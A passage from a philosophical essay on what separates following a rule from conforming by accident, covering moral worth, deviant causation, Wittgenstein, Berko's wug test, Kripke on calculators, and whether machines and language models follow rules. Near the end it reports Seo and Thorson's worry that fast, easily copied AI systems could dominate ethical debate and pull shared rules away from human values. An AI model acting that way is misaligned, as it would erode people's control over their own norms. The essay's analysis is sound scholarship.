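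The critic can answer that floods, trees and sheep do have something in common, since they all stop traffic. Perhaps accidents do too, since in each case the person's ability doesn't explain why she conformed. If so, there is a positive condition after all, because her conformity must come from her ability. Tanney could accept this, because an ability needn't involve consulting a rule, but she would then have to say which abilities count. A clock's conformity comes from its ability to keep time, and a seal's from its training. Ryle would answer that neither is trying to get things right. This seems the right sort of answer, and it means that the absence of accident is only part of what earns Greta her credit.

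### What keeps conformity from being an accident?

Greta tipped the milk in and Sam spilled it, so the two cases differ in what caused the milk to land in the bowl. A defender of Fodor could add that the causes of Greta's action include something in her brain, perhaps an encoded recipe. If so, an inner cause separates Greta from Sam, and Tanney has brought back the kind of theory she rejects.

Tanney agrees that intelligent behaviour may look the same in a photograph as behaviour that isn't intelligent, that we need a way to tell them apart, and that a person's intentions are relevant. But she denies that when we attribute an intention to someone, we are naming a state located roughly in the brain. In her view, we are indicating which standards are relevant to what the person is doing. Watery dough counts against Greta if she intends to make cookies, but it may not if she intends to make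 a mash for her hens. Sam intended to reach the salt, so we can criticise him for being clumsy, but not for misjudging the milk.

An example of Ryle's, which Bäckström and Gustafsson discuss, supports her. Ryle compares saying that a bird is flying south with saying that it is migrating. The second description explains the flight by relating it to how birds of that kind behave, but it doesn't report a second event inside the bird. Similarly, a soldier who obediently fixes his bayonet performs one act, not an act of fixing it and a separate inner act of obeying.

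These examples show that the difference between Greta and Sam needn't be an extra event in Greta's head, but the causes of behaviour can still matter. A bird that a gale blows south isn't migrating. Suppose doctors discover a device in Greta's arm that a stranger has been using, without her knowledge, to control how much milk she pours. This hidden fact about her body would make us stop crediting her with measuring the milk, even though nobody watching her had ever seen anything wrong.

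Tanney could fall back on one of Ryle's arguments. People regularly judge one another's abilities, and they settle disputes about them by pointing to what someone says and does. If the truth of these judgements depended on hidden processes, it would be a mystery how people make them so well. This argument is convincing if nobody could ever observe the processes, but less convincing if people just don't usually check them. Shoppers are quite good at judging whether milk is fresh, though its freshness depends on bacteria they never see.

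Tanney's view is more plausible if she concedes that Greta's credit depends partly on what goes on inside Greta, including the absence of the device. Tanney can still deny that the credit requires any *particular* mechanism, such as an encoded recipe, just as Karen and Mette deserve the same marks in English although their brains work differently.

The swamp duplicate of Rosa is a harder case. Ryle says that calling the soldier obedient implies that he has learned some lessons and not forgotten them, and the duplicate has never had a lesson. But as Tanney reads them, Bäckström and Gustafsson claim that calling a performance skilful makes it appropriate to ask about criticism and correction, not that every skilful performance must have resulted from training. A passenger can ask the duplicate why she stopped, and she can reconsider if she stopped too late. The lightning gave her this ability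 by accident, but she uses it when she stops at the sign, so her stop isn't accidental in the way that Sam's tablespoon of milk was.

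## How can accidental compliance be told from the real thing?

Anyone who saw Sam knock over the jug would know that he added the right amount of milk by accident, but other accidents are harder to spot. Suppose four grocers on one street all sell a loaf of bread for £2, which is a fair price. The first meant to charge £3 but pressed the wrong key when he printed the label. The second always charges double what the flour cost him, which happens to be a fair price this year. The third copies the price in her neighbour's window. The fourth charges a fair price only because a reputation for honesty brings in customers.

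All four grocers conform to the rule of charging a fair price, but each seems to do so by some kind of accident. They conform by chance, through a rival rule that has agreed with fairness so far, by copying, and from an ulterior motive. This grouping is informal, and none of the philosophers discussed here proposes it. The kinds also overlap, since we could say that the woman who copies follows a rival rule of charging whatever her neighbour charges. Separating them still helps, because different evidence would expose each grocer. The man who pressed the wrong key will probably get tomorrow's label right and charge £3. If the cost of flour rises sharply, the grocer who doubles it may no longer charge a fair price. The woman who copies will overcharge as soon as her neighbour does. But the grocer who cares about his reputation might charge fair prices for the rest of his life, and it is less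 obvious what is accidental about his conformity.

### The honest shopkeeper

The last grocer comes from Immanuel Kant, who thought that such a man does the right thing but his action has no *moral worth*. In the current debate, an action has moral worth if the agent deserves moral praise for it. Nearly everyone agrees that an action lacks moral worth if it is right only by accident, but they disagree about what counts as an accident.

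The grocer is right by accident because his reason for charging £2 has nothing to do with what makes it right to charge £2. Arpaly argues in *Moral Worth* that the accident can't be fully explained by the fact that pursuing profit often leads people to cheat. Even in a world where an invisible hand made honesty pay every time, the grocer wouldn't deserve credit for his prices. She compares him to someone who reads *Lolita* because he loves scandal. The book is a great novel, but he chose it for reasons that don't interest a literary critic.

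Sylvan (2012), in *The Foundations of Epistemic Kantianism*, has a similar example about driving. A man drives through Newark, Delaware, where the limit is, say, 25 miles per hour, at exactly 24, because David Bowie was 24 when he wrote the song that is playing. If the man listens to Bowie only where the speed limit matches Bowie's age when he wrote the song, he will keep to the limit reliably, but the limit will play no part in his thinking. So conformity can be accidental in the relevant sense without being unlikely. Sylvan adds that this may hardly matter with speed limits, since we mainly want drivers to keep to them reliably.

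Tal and Tierney (2023), in *Cruel Intentions and Evil Deeds*, describe two main views of what the grocer lacks. On one view, an action is morally worthy when the agent does it because it is right. On the other, it is morally worthy when she does it because of the features that make it right, whether or not she thinks of them as making it right. Arpaly holds the second view, as does Markovits (2010), who says in *Acting for the Right Reasons* that the agent's reasons for acting must coincide with the reasons why she ought to act.

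Arpaly supports this view with two examples. Ron is a Jewish extremist who thinks that killing people is generally fine but that killing Jews is wrong. He wants to kill Tamara, and he holds back only because she is Jewish and he wants to do the right thing. He does the right thing by accident, because Tamara's ethnicity isn't what makes it wrong to kill her. In the opposite case, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery although he believes that this is stealing and therefore wrong. On Arpaly's reading, Huck can't bring himself to turn Jim in because he has come to see Jim as a person like himself. He deserves praise for acting on that reason, even though he doesn't know that it is a moral one.

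In *Moral Worth and Moral Knowledge*, Paulina Sliwa defends the other view, that a morally worthy action comes from a concern for doing what is right together with the *knowledge* that the action is right. On this view, Ron's action seems to lack moral worth, since a belief based on such a principle is hardly knowledge. But the view also implies that Huckleberry's action has no moral worth, which is hard to accept if Arpaly has described his motives correctly.

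Another difficulty for the knowledge requirement comes from a case called "Texting the Rabbi" in Sinhababu's *Moral Worth in Gettier Cases* (2024). Two people text a moral question to a wise rabbi. One gets the rabbi's answer. The other gets an answer from a thief who has stolen the rabbi's phone and happens to say just what the rabbi would have said. Only the first person knows what is right, but Sinhababu thinks both deserve equal praise if they act on the answer.

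Arpaly's view faces an objection too. Suppose a kind man helps a stranger lift a heavy television into a van because she is struggling. This is the right thing to do if she is moving house, and her struggling is part of what makes it right. But if he would have helped just as gladly had she been stealing the television, it looks like luck that he did the right thing. *Moral Worth and Accidentally Right Actions* (Coates, 2021) answers this kind of objection by appealing to conditional reasons. For example, the stranger's struggling might be a reason to help her only if the television is hers. If the man treats it that way, he will stop helping once he suspects a theft, and it is no longer an accident that he does the right thing.

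This answer makes his credit depend on what he would have done in other circumstances. Many philosophers want to avoid this, because they think that what someone would have done elsewhere doesn't determine what she deserves for what she actually did. Isserow (2019), in *Moral Worth and Doing the Right Thing by Accident*, argues that neither side can keep this idea along with the usual understanding of an accident, on which an action is non-accidental only if the agent would also have acted rightly had things been a little different. Isserow proposes a weaker requirement, on which it is enough that the agent acts rightly out of morally relevant concerns and does so *competently*. This is close to the suggestion that Greta deserves credit for her cookies because they come from her ability to bake.

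Moral worth and rule-following do not always go together, however. A chess player who cares only about the prize money still follows the rules of chess. If the grocer looks up the fair price of bread every morning and charges exactly that, he is following a rule about fair prices, even if he does it for the money. His motive makes his honesty accidental for the purposes of moral praise. That motive casts doubt on his rule-following only if it would sometimes lead him to drop the rule, for instance when a tourist who will never come back asks for a loaf. The person who texts the thief may deserve praise for trying to do right, but if she asked what a rule requires, she conforms to it by luck.

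### Reasons that work in the wrong way

An agent can even do the right thing because she has the right reason, and still succeed by accident. Brewer (1995), in *Mental Causation*, retells Davidson's example of an exhausted climber who is holding another climber on a rope. She wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and she suddenly realises that letting go would rid her of both. The thought unnerves her so much that her grip loosens and he falls. Her desire and belief gave her a reason to let go and caused her to let go, but she didn't drop him intentionally. Philosophers call this *deviant causation*.

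A learner driver sees a red light and realises that she has to stop. The realisation makes her panic, and her foot jerks onto the brake. Her acceptance of the rule explains why the car stopped, but she didn't stop it by following the rule.

Brewer also discusses a woman who knows there are five boys in a room. A hypnotist has arranged that her next belief, whatever it is, will make her believe there are twelve children there. She sees seven girls and comes to believe there are twelve children. Her answer is correct, and what she saw both supports it and caused it, but she hasn't worked it out. In Brewer's view, the reason must cause the belief *because* it supports that belief. He admits that this phrase is only a placeholder for an explanation.

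New cases would expose this woman quickly. If she had seen eight girls, she would still have believed that there were twelve children. The climber's nerves are equally insensitive to her reasons, because her hand would have loosened even if getting rid of the weight had required pulling a lever. But Brewer imagines a benevolent hypnotist who stays with the woman permanently and gives her the right answer to every sum. She would pass any test of new sums, but Brewer denies that she would be able to add, because each answer would come to her as a hunch and she would have no idea why it was right. His demand for some sense of why one is right is reasonable for sums. It is less clear what it amounts to for "red", if Wright is correct that a competent speaker has no further reason for calling a tomato red.

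### The first word a pupil reads

Teachers often have to distinguish luck from ability, and Wittgenstein discusses how they do it in sections 156 and 157 of the *Philosophical Investigations*. He uses "reading" to mean turning written signs into sounds, with or without understanding them, and imagines a teacher training people to do this. A beginner who sees a written word makes some noise, and now and then it happens to be roughly right. A bystander says that the beginner is reading, but the teacher says it was an accident. When the pupil keeps getting the next words right, the teacher says, "Now he can read!"

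Whether the teacher was wrong about that earlier word depends on which word the pupil really read first, and Wittgenstein thinks it makes no sense to ask that. We could give the question a sense by stipulating, for example, that the first word someone reads is the first in a run of fifty that he gets right. The question would also make sense for a machine that works like a pianola, because we could say that it began to read when someone connected certain wires. But the change in the pupil is a change in how he behaves, and it needn't happen at any particular word.

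Wittgenstein asks how we know that something in the pupil's brain must have changed at a definite moment when he began to read. Scientists might discover such a moment, and it would then be sensible to date his reading from it. But teachers could already tell readers from non-readers without this discovery. We can also be sure that the pupil can read now even though no word was the first he read, just as a man can be bald even though there was no single hair whose loss made him bald.

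For Wittgenstein, correct answers like these are a criterion of the pupil's ability. In section 146, which discusses a pupil continuing a series of numbers, he considers the objection that understanding is really a state that is the source of the correct answers, and replies that "The application is still a criterion of understanding." He also cannot say how many correct answers the pupil must give before the teacher may say that the pupil has mastered the series.

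Thinking of the right formula isn't enough to show that a pupil is following a rule. In one of Wittgenstein's examples, someone writes 1, 5, 11, 19, 29, and an observer finds the rule when he thinks of n² + n − 1. Another observer might notice that the differences are 4, 6, 8 and 10, and a third might continue the series without thinking of anything. The formula could also occur to someone who didn't understand it. According to Wittgenstein, the circumstances in which the formula occurs to the observer entitle him to say "Now I can go on". These presumably include his having learned algebra and used such formulas before.

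Feelings aren't a reliable sign either. A man who has memorised a Russian sentence and pretends to read it from the page will probably feel that he is cheating. But if a drug gave a fluent reader the same feeling while he read out a text he had never seen before, we would still say he was reading. In another case, a drugged man looks at five meaningless marks and reads them as A B O V E. Shown the marks in reverse order, he reads E V O B A. If he keeps to these letters in further tests, Wittgenstein says, we would be inclined to say he has made up an alphabet and is reading by it. His first answer could have been random, but his answer to the reversed marks gives us a reason to think it wasn't.

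There is no sharp line between answering at random and following a strange rule. Wittgenstein imagines a pupil who uses a table to copy printed letters into handwriting. If he always writes *b* for A, *c* for B and so on, he is still using the table, though in an unusual way. Wittgenstein then imagines him writing *n* for the first A, *o* for the next and *p* for the one after, and asks where the boundary lies between this and writing letters at random. A pupil whose answers look random to his teacher may therefore be following a different rule that she hasn't recognised yet.

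### The wug test

An agent can also conform to a rule from memory alone. A child who says "witches" may know how English speakers form plurals, or she may just have heard the word. To tell the difference, the psychologist Jean Berko tested children on words she had invented, which they could not have heard before (*The Child's Learning of English Morphology*, 1958). She showed each child a drawing of a bird-like creature and said, "This is a wug." Then she showed the child two of the creatures, said, "There are two...", and waited for the child to finish the sentence.

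Berko gave the whole test to 80 children aged between four and seven, 19 from a preschool and 61 from the first grade of a nearby school. Another 14 preschoolers answered about half of the questions on word endings. Twelve adults, all college graduates, took the test too, and Berko counted a child's answer as correct if it matched what adults said. Some of the results for plurals were:

| Word | Children who gave the correct plural |
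|---|---|
| glass | 91% |
| wug | 91% |
| lun | 86% |
| kra | 79% |
| tass | 36% |
| gutch | 36% |
| niz | 28% |

The high score for "wugs" shows that most of the children weren't relying only on memorised plurals. The result for "kra" is stronger evidence in one respect. English doesn't allow an *s* sound straight after the *g* in "wug", so a child who adds a hissing sound there has to add a *z*. English allows either sound after "kra", yet no child added an *s*. The children who got the plural wrong just repeated "kra".

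Nearly all of the children gave "glasses" as the plural of "glass", but only about a third gave "tasses" for the made-up word "tass", and 62% confidently said "one tass, two tass". Anyone who tested only familiar words would have credited them with the adult rule. Berko concludes that the children's rules for plurals differ from adults' rules. The children seem to add *s* or *z* to new words but leave a word alone if it already ends in a hissing or buzzing sound. This rule, together with a few memorised plurals such as "glasses", gives the adult plural for many of the words they know.

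The American Scholar's *What Toddlers Know They Don't Know About Plurals* quotes an interview from decades after the study in which Berko said it showed that "young children do have rules". Her test rules out plain memory, but it is less clear that it rules out resemblance. A child might say "wugs" because "wug" sounds like "bug" and she knows "bugs", without having any general rule about plurals. Quine would add that a rule can fit all of the child's plurals without guiding her.

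*Children's Expressive and Receptive Knowledge of the English Regular Plural* cites earlier research suggesting that children form plurals of new words well before the age of two but use the plural inconsistently for familiar objects. A parent who hears a toddler say "two shoe" therefore can't conclude that the child has no rule for plurals.

### Ten red lights

Hugo comes to ten red lights and stops at all of them. If he had been deciding at random, with an even chance of stopping each time, the probability of ten stops would be (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. The probability that Hugo decides at random, given his ten stops, also depends on how common such drivers are, but the stops are strong evidence that he doesn't.

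Ten stops in a row are much weaker evidence against the possibility that a driver is only a little careless. Someone who stops at nine red lights out of ten, on average, has a 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, chance of stopping at ten in a row. The chance of a perfect record doesn't fall below 5% until the 29th light.

More stops of the same kind are no evidence against some other explanations of Hugo's behaviour. Suppose there was always a car in front of him and it always stopped. If he was just copying it, he was certain to stop all ten times, just as he was if he was following the rule. The same is true if he stops only where there is a camera and all ten junctions had one. So if we initially thought Hugo was as likely to be a copier as a rule-follower, we should still think so however many such stops we see.

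What we need is a case in which the two kinds of driver would do different things:

| How Hugo might decide | Chance of ten stops in ten | A case that would expose him |
|---|---|---|
| At random, half the time | 1 in 1,024 | More red lights of any kind |
| By copying the car ahead | Certain, if that car always stopped | The car ahead drives through a red light |
| By whether there is a camera | Certain, if every junction had one | A red light with no camera |
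| By whether the top lamp is lit | Certain, if red was always at the top | A signal with its lamps side by side |

Going by the lamp's position rather than its colour needn't make a driver's conformity accidental. A colour-blind driver may stop when the top lamp is lit because he knows that it is the red one. At a signal with its lamps side by side, he might drive through red by mistake, but he would be alarmed when he found out, and next time he would ask which lamp was red. Someone who thought the law was about top lamps would see nothing to correct. Both drivers would fail the same test, so we would need to see how they responded to the mistake to know which of them had been trying to stop at red.

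Even if Hugo passes all the tests in the table, some rival rules will still fit what he does, as they did for Omar. One is "stop at red in the circumstances of these tests, and drive through in all others", which we could adjust to fit any further test. But if Hugo has a gadget on his dashboard that warns him about cameras, we have a particular reason to test him at a junction without a camera. We have no such reason to suspect that he is following a rule about our tests.

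### Matching the test to the doubt

The best way to test whether someone has been lucky, has memorised the answers, is copying or is following a rival rule is to give them new cases in which that explanation would lead to a different result. New cases are less useful for detecting an ulterior motive. If honesty were always profitable, Kant's grocer, who charges fair prices for the sake of profit, would charge them in every new case we could arrange.

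We might also doubt whether people are trying to get anything right, and watching how they treat their mistakes answers that doubt. In section 54 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein notes that a rule may help in teaching a game, be a tool that players use during the game, or be something that observers read off from how people play. He asks how an observer in the last case could tell a mistake from a correct move, and answers that players behave in characteristic ways when they make mistakes. For comparison, he says we could recognise that someone was correcting a slip of the tongue even if we didn't know their language.

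A teacher writing in Aeon describes an adult learner who leaves out vowels, writing "wnt" for "went". If the teacher corrects him once, he leaves them out again the next time. His errors are systematic, and a teacher who tested only his consonants would think he could spell. Until corrections begin to change what he writes, there is little reason to credit him with the ordinary spelling rule.

Anyone applying this test also has to check what the person is correcting. If Hugo rolls over the line and swears, he may be annoyed that he broke the rule, or he may have seen the camera flash. Asking for his reasons may help. Asking is also the obvious way to find out that the learner's foot jerked onto the brake, since she would probably say that she panicked. But people can lie about their reasons or not know them. Huckleberry Finn, for example, would have said that he helped Jim because he was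 too weak to do the right thing.

Hugo's own account of his rule may also differ from other people's. In section 82, Wittgenstein says that "the rule by which he proceeds" might mean the hypothesis that best describes what we see someone do, the rule he looks up, or the rule he gives when we ask him. If Hugo stops only where there are cameras, the first is "stop at red if there is a camera". The second might be the rule in his driving manual, and he might sincerely tell us that he always stops at red. Wittgenstein adds that sometimes we can't see any clear rule in what a person does, and the person can't give us one that he will stick to. It is then unclear what "the rule by which he proceeds" means.

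If we suspect Hugo stops only to avoid a fine or to impress an examiner, we have to find out what he does when he thinks nobody is watching. An ordinary driving test can't show this, because an examiner in the passenger seat has the same effect on him as a camera. A hidden observer at a quiet junction would do better, as long as Hugo doesn't suspect she is there. If he believes there are hidden cameras everywhere, he will stop there too. For road safety this may be good enough, as it was for the driver who listened to Bowie. But his passengers might still want to know why he stops, because he might drive straight through if he learned that the city had switched its cameras off.

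## Do calculators and programmed machines follow rules?

A red-light camera is designed to photograph any car that crosses the line while the light is red, so it's no accident that it photographs the right cars almost every time. Yet most people would hesitate to say that it follows a rule. If following a rule just meant reliably and non-accidentally doing what the rule requires, the camera would be a better rule-follower than Hugo.

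### Wittgenstein's accidental calculator

Raleigh, in *Wittgenstein’s Remarks on Technology and Mental Mechanisms*, collects what Wittgenstein wrote about machines such as looms, pianolas and calculators. In *Remarks on the Foundations of Mathematics* (part V, section 2, in the numbering of the 1978 edition), Wittgenstein asks whether a calculating machine calculates. He imagines one that came into existence by accident and produces the product of 25 and 20 when someone accidentally presses its keys or an animal walks over them. He replies that the signs of mathematics must also have a use "in mufti" (in civilian clothes). People use "500" to count bricks and pay bills as well as to do sums.

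The example combines several accidents, and it is easier to judge if we change one at a time. Suppose a shopkeeper finds the accidental machine and uses it to work out her invoices. It seems natural to say that the *shopkeeper* is calculating with the machine's help, just as someone might cut bread with a sharp flint that nobody made. Now suppose that engineers built the machine, and a cat walks over its keys in an empty office. The machine works perfectly, but nobody is calculating anything. So the use seems to matter more than the origin. Rosa's swamp duplicate also came about by accident, but she can use her sums to pay her bills.

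Being human isn't enough to count as following a rule either. In the next section, Wittgenstein describes a "human calculating machine" trained to read through proofs. It nods after each correct step, and shakes its head and stops when it finds a mistake. He adds that we could imagine it as "otherwise perfectly imbecile". Its nods conform to the rules of inference, and it even responds to mistakes, which is usually a good sign that someone is following a rule. But it has no use for a proof, so its nods are little better evidence of rule-following than the 500 on the calculator.

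### Turing's clerks

In a 1936 paper, the English mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that works on a long tape divided into squares. It can read the symbol in one square, write or erase a symbol there, and move one square left or right. A table of instructions determines what it does at each step. Turing introduced the machine by comparing it to a person working out a number, and he used "computer" to mean such a person. Wittgenstein owned a copy of the paper, and Turing attended some of his classes. Wittgenstein wrote of Turing's machines, "These machines are humans who calculate," in *Remarks on the Philosophy of Psychology* (volume 1, section 1096).

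Raleigh finds the remark somewhat cryptic and takes it to allow that a person can carry out a Turing machine's procedure. Floyd (2018), in *Teaching and learning with Wittgenstein and Turing*, goes further and reads Wittgenstein's mature work on rule-following as an informed, critical response to Turing's account of a step in a formal system. Turing's influence can't fully explain that work, because Wittgenstein was already worrying about rules and mechanisms in the early 1930s.

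We can see what the remark might imply by imagining a clerk who multiplies numbers by following one of Turing's tables. One of her instructions says, "If the square contains a 1, erase it and move left." She follows this instruction, since she reads it and does what it says. But she may have no idea that the whole procedure is multiplication, in which case she only conforms to the rule for multiplication. If a machine takes the same steps, its resemblance to her is then no reason to credit it with following that rule, since she isn't following it either. It is also unclear whether the machine follows even the individual instructions in the table, since its parts may simply move as the table requires. Wittgenstein says something similar in *Remarks on the Foundations of Mathematics* (part IV, section 20), where he writes that if calculating looks to us like the action of a machine, then the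 machine is the person doing the calculation.

### The machine as a symbol

Old adding machines had a row of wheels numbered from 0 to 9. Whenever a wheel passed from 9 to 0, a metal tooth carried the one by moving the next wheel forward a digit. Someone who studies a drawing of the wheels can work out that adding 68 and 57 will bring them to 125. This can make it seem that the answer to every sum is somehow already in the machine.

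In section 193 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein discusses the temptation to talk as if a machine's parts could move only in one way, forgetting that they might bend, break off or melt. He thinks we are then using the machine, or a drawing of it, as a *symbol* of a certain way of moving. He compares giving someone the drawing to telling him a number by calling it the twenty-fifth in the series 1, 4, 9, 16, ... The person will arrive at 625 only if he continues the series as we do.

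A drawing fixes a machine's movement only for people who know how to read it. The movement still seems more fixed in the symbol than in the real machine, because a tooth in a drawing can't snap. Wittgenstein says in section 194 that when people do philosophy, they think of a machine's possible movements as already in it in some mysterious way.

### A calculator that gives the wrong sum

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Kripke considers and rejects the answer that Jones means addition because she is a machine whose operations embody that function. If "machine" refers to a program written on paper, the sceptic can interpret the program in a quus-like way, as he did with Jones's instructions about counting marbles. If it refers to an actual machine, Kripke raises two difficulties.

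Any actual machine is finite. Suppose an adding machine has eight wheels. It can show 100 million numbers, from 0 to 99,999,999, so there are 10¹⁶ sums someone could set up on it. If someone adds 1 to 99,999,999, all the wheels return to 0. We say that the machine adds but has run out of wheels. But its movements fit equally well with a function that matches addition for totals up to 99,999,999 and then starts again from 0.

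The other difficulty is that machines break down. Suppose the teeth that do the carrying have worn away, and someone enters 68 + 57. The units wheel goes from 8 to 5 and the tens wheel from 6 to 1, but nothing carries, so the machine shows 15. We would say that the machine is broken. But it conforms to the rule of adding each column separately and ignoring anything to carry. Clerks who put messages into numerical codes often added digits this way, so that the person at the other end could recover each digit separately. An engineer building a machine for a cipher office might deliberately leave out the carrying teeth, and her machine would be faulty if it showed 125 instead of 15.

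Kripke concludes that a machine's physical properties alone don't determine whether it is malfunctioning. That depends on the program its designer intended it to carry out, and the designer might even have been counting on a gear to slip. So comparing Jones to a machine doesn't answer the sceptic. We would first have to know what the designer meant by "addition", and the sceptic can ask the same questions about the designer as about Jones.

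Wittgenstein had made much the same point in *Philosophical Grammar*, with a pianola in such bad condition that the holes in its paper roll produce hisses and bangs. We can say that the holes mean whatever notes they would produce on a pianola in good condition only if we already know what counts as good condition. Miller and Sultanescu raised the same difficulty for Warren's normal situations.

It doesn't help to define "add 2" as whatever a certain computer program prints. Seo and Thorson argue in *Computation, Rule Following, and Ethics in AIs* that writing the program already requires following the rules of a programming language. They add that real computers can have design errors and manufacturing defects, and can break down. In 1994, a mathematician found that Intel's Pentium chip got some divisions slightly wrong. This was a design error, as entries were missing from a table built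 into the chip. Nothing had broken, and the chip did what its circuits made it do, but we call its answers mistakes because Intel meant it to divide.

Faults may not depend only on the designer's intention. If a shopkeeper buys the cipher machine by mistake, it will give her wrong totals while doing just what its designer intended, so the user's purposes matter too. And if Millikan is right, hearts can malfunction although nobody designed them. But these cases still support Kripke's main point, because in each of them a malfunction depends on a purpose or a history, which we couldn't discover by examining the mechanism alone.

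### Is it the designer who follows the rule?

Tanney says that if anyone follows a rule when a computer runs, it is the designer. The designer decides how to interpret the rule and build it into the machine, and has to anticipate new cases. In her view, when a program draws a valid inference, this shows the programmer's intelligence, not the computer's.

Tanney compares the designers of *expert systems*, programs that imitate specialists such as doctors, to the makers of *Final Fantasy*, a 2001 film with computer-generated characters. The filmmakers recorded stuntmen walking, climbing and jumping, and transferred the movements to digital skeletons. When the heroine seems to jump, the movement is a stuntman's. Similarly, the designers of an expert system study what competent people do and turn it into rules for the machine.

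Tanney extends this to neural networks in a footnote. Nobody writes out a network's rules line by line. Instead, a training procedure adjusts the strengths of the connections between its units until it gives the right outputs. But she points out that the trainer decides which outputs count as right.

Tanney seems correct about where the standard comes from, but it is odd to say that the designer follows the rule whenever the machine runs. The designer may be asleep or dead when someone uses her calculator to add 68 and 57. Wittgenstein said in the Blue Book that a rule doesn't act at a distance, and he used this to set aside a chess player's earlier lessons. The designer's work is also in the past by the time the machine runs. It seems better to say that she followed the rules of arithmetic while building the machine, and that perhaps nobody follows them when it runs on its own. Tanney's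 claim is conditional, so she can accept this.

Her remark about trainers doesn't show that a trained network can't follow rules either. Omar's teacher also decided what counted as right while he was learning to add 2, yet when he writes 1002 we credit him and not her, because he can now apply the standard himself. If his teacher wrote 1004 on the board by mistake, he could tell her that it was wrong and explain why. An adding machine plainly can't do anything like this, but to deny that a trained machine follows a rule, we would need to show that it can't either.

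### A till that looks up the tax

Some machines do more than conform to a rule. When someone scans a packet of biscuits in a British shop, the till looks up the product's tax rate in a file and adds the tax. The rate is zero for plain biscuits but not for chocolate ones. In December 2008 the government cut the standard rate from 17.5% to 15%, and the till charged the new rate once someone in the shop had changed the figure in the file.

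This till meets several of the usual tests for following a rule. It contains an expression of the rule, consults it and applies the rule to the packet on the counter. It can also apply the rule to the wrong thing, for instance if someone has stuck the wrong barcode on the biscuits. The symbol of the rule forms part of the calculation, as the Blue Book requires, and by that test the till does better than a shopkeeper who knows all the prices by heart.

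Tanney would reply, as she did to Fodor, that the figure in the file is only *interpretable* as a rule, and that nothing in the till interprets it as one. Dennett thinks this is a point about words, and he finds it helpful for some purposes to compare parts of a computer's switching machinery to contractors and subcontractors. Tanney answers that if the comparison is helpful, it helps the designer.

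Dennett is right that much of this dispute is verbal, since both sides can agree about what the till does and which figure makes it do it. But they must still explain a difference in how we correct mistakes. If the shop keeps charging the old rate, the tax office will write to the shopkeeper. Once she knows the rate has changed, she can also correct her price labels and work out which customers are owed a refund. Correcting the till just means changing the figure. Until someone does, nothing in the till treats the old figure as a mistake. So the till has the kind of inner representation Fodor asked for, but not the attitude towards its own performance that Brandom and Ginsborg require.

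An engineer could narrow this gap by having the till compare its file with the government's published rates every night and correct any differences, much as Ines checks her notches against her shells. It is harder to say what this till lacks. One possible answer, drawn from Wittgenstein's remark about mufti, is that the till has no use for the tax rate outside its sums, whereas Ines presumably wants to know what day it is.

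### Could a machine learn to follow rules?

At the start of the *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein describes a grocer who receives a slip of paper marked "five red apples". He opens a drawer labelled "apples", finds the word "red" on a colour chart, and counts up to five, taking out an apple of that colour at each number. Proudfoot and Copeland, in *Turing, Wittgenstein and the Science of the Mind*, argue that on Wittgenstein's view two people might both do this while only one followed the rules and understood the request. So going through the same steps wouldn't be enough to show that a computer understood it.

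They find three further requirements in Wittgenstein. A rule-follower acts within a society that has rules and customs. Her actions result from other people training her in what she ought to do. She also makes claims about whether her actions, and other people's, are correct. A calculator has some place in our customs, since people rely on it in shops and schools, but nobody has trained it in this way and it makes no claims about what is correct.

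Diane Proudfoot, in *Robots and Rule-following* (2004), concludes that most, perhaps all, future computers and robots will not reason, use language or have concepts. Natarajan, in *Does Content Effect in LLMs Point to Genuine Reasoning?*, reports that she considers the obstacle pragmatic and not one of principle, but disagrees with her about language models. Her conclusion doesn't rest on the material the machines are made of. Wittgenstein also seems to leave room for a machine that thinks. In sections 359 and 360 of the *Investigations*, he says that the human body comes as close as possible to being a machine, and that we say only of a human being "and what is like one" that it thinks. Raleigh takes this to allow that an inorganic machine could count as thinking if it had the right surroundings and history.

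If the obstacle is practical, there may be little reason to overcome it. Raising a robot like a child would take years, and a machine that merely conforms to rules would often do the job as well. Proudfoot thinks her argument supports researchers who want powerful information-processing systems and don't mind whether the systems think. In a passage that Seo and Thorson quote, she suggests that a machine's inability to follow rules may be "as unimportant as the lack of a face or mother".

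The requirement of training is less clear for machines because people can copy them. Suppose a company brings up a robot that, after ten years of lessons, can play chess, object to illegal moves and explain what is wrong with them. The company then copies its memory into a thousand new robots. None of the new robots has had a lesson, but it would be strange to say that they only conform to the rules of chess while the first robot follows them. Proudfoot could reply that the first robot's lessons are part of the copies' history, so their abilities come from real training, unlike those of Rosa's swamp duplicate. But an engineer might instead study trained chess players and build the same abilities directly into a robot. If copying abilities from a trained robot is good enough, it is hard to see why building them in this way wouldn't be.

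Seo and Thorson also emphasise history and surroundings, but they don't think anything about rules is beyond computation. They argue that we can write any rule, including a moral one, as a procedure that links conditions to consequences and leaves gaps for the situation to fill. For example, to apply the rule "When shopping in a store do not remove items without first paying for them", an agent must work out whether it is in a store, which requires further rules. They assume that people's moral reasoning is also computation.

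They distinguish *rule governed* behaviour from behaviour that is also *rule following*. A falling rock is rule governed, and so is every AI system. A rule-follower, by contrast, can make mistakes, and a community of language users settles what counts as a mistake. They take this from Wittgenstein's argument that nobody can follow a rule privately. They infer that examining a machine at a single moment can't show whether it follows rules, because this depends on how it has developed while interacting with the outside world.

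A story by the playwright Jean Kerr illustrates the difficulty of writing rules down. Before a dinner party, she told her three young boys not to go into the living room, use the guest towels or leave their bicycles on the front steps. They ate the daisies on the dining table, which she had not thought to forbid. A programmer who gives a robot a list of rules may likewise find that it does something unwanted that the list doesn't rule out. But Kerr could explain to her sons what they had done wrong and hope that they would apply the lesson to other flowers, such as tulips.

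Seo and Thorson say that learning and following ethical rules requires *ongoing* engagement with a community. This claim would be too strong for arithmetic, since someone who spends a winter alone in Antarctica doesn't stop following the rules of addition. It is more plausible for ethical rules, which communities keep discussing and revising. Seo and Thorson think people might one day build a machine that could take part in these discussions. They worry that such machines would reason much faster than people and be easy to copy, and so might soon dominate the discussions and move the shared rules away from human values.

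## Do language models and AI agents follow rules?

A till charges the right tax because programmers wrote instructions that make it look up the rate. Nobody writes instructions like these for a *language model*, the kind of neural network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) explains that developers first train it to predict the next word or part of a word in a huge amount of text, and then train it further on sample conversations and on people's rankings of its answers. But people can give the trained model a rule in words, and it can quote the rule, explain it and change its answer when someone points out a mistake. An *AI agent* is a language model that can also act, for example by sending emails or making payments.

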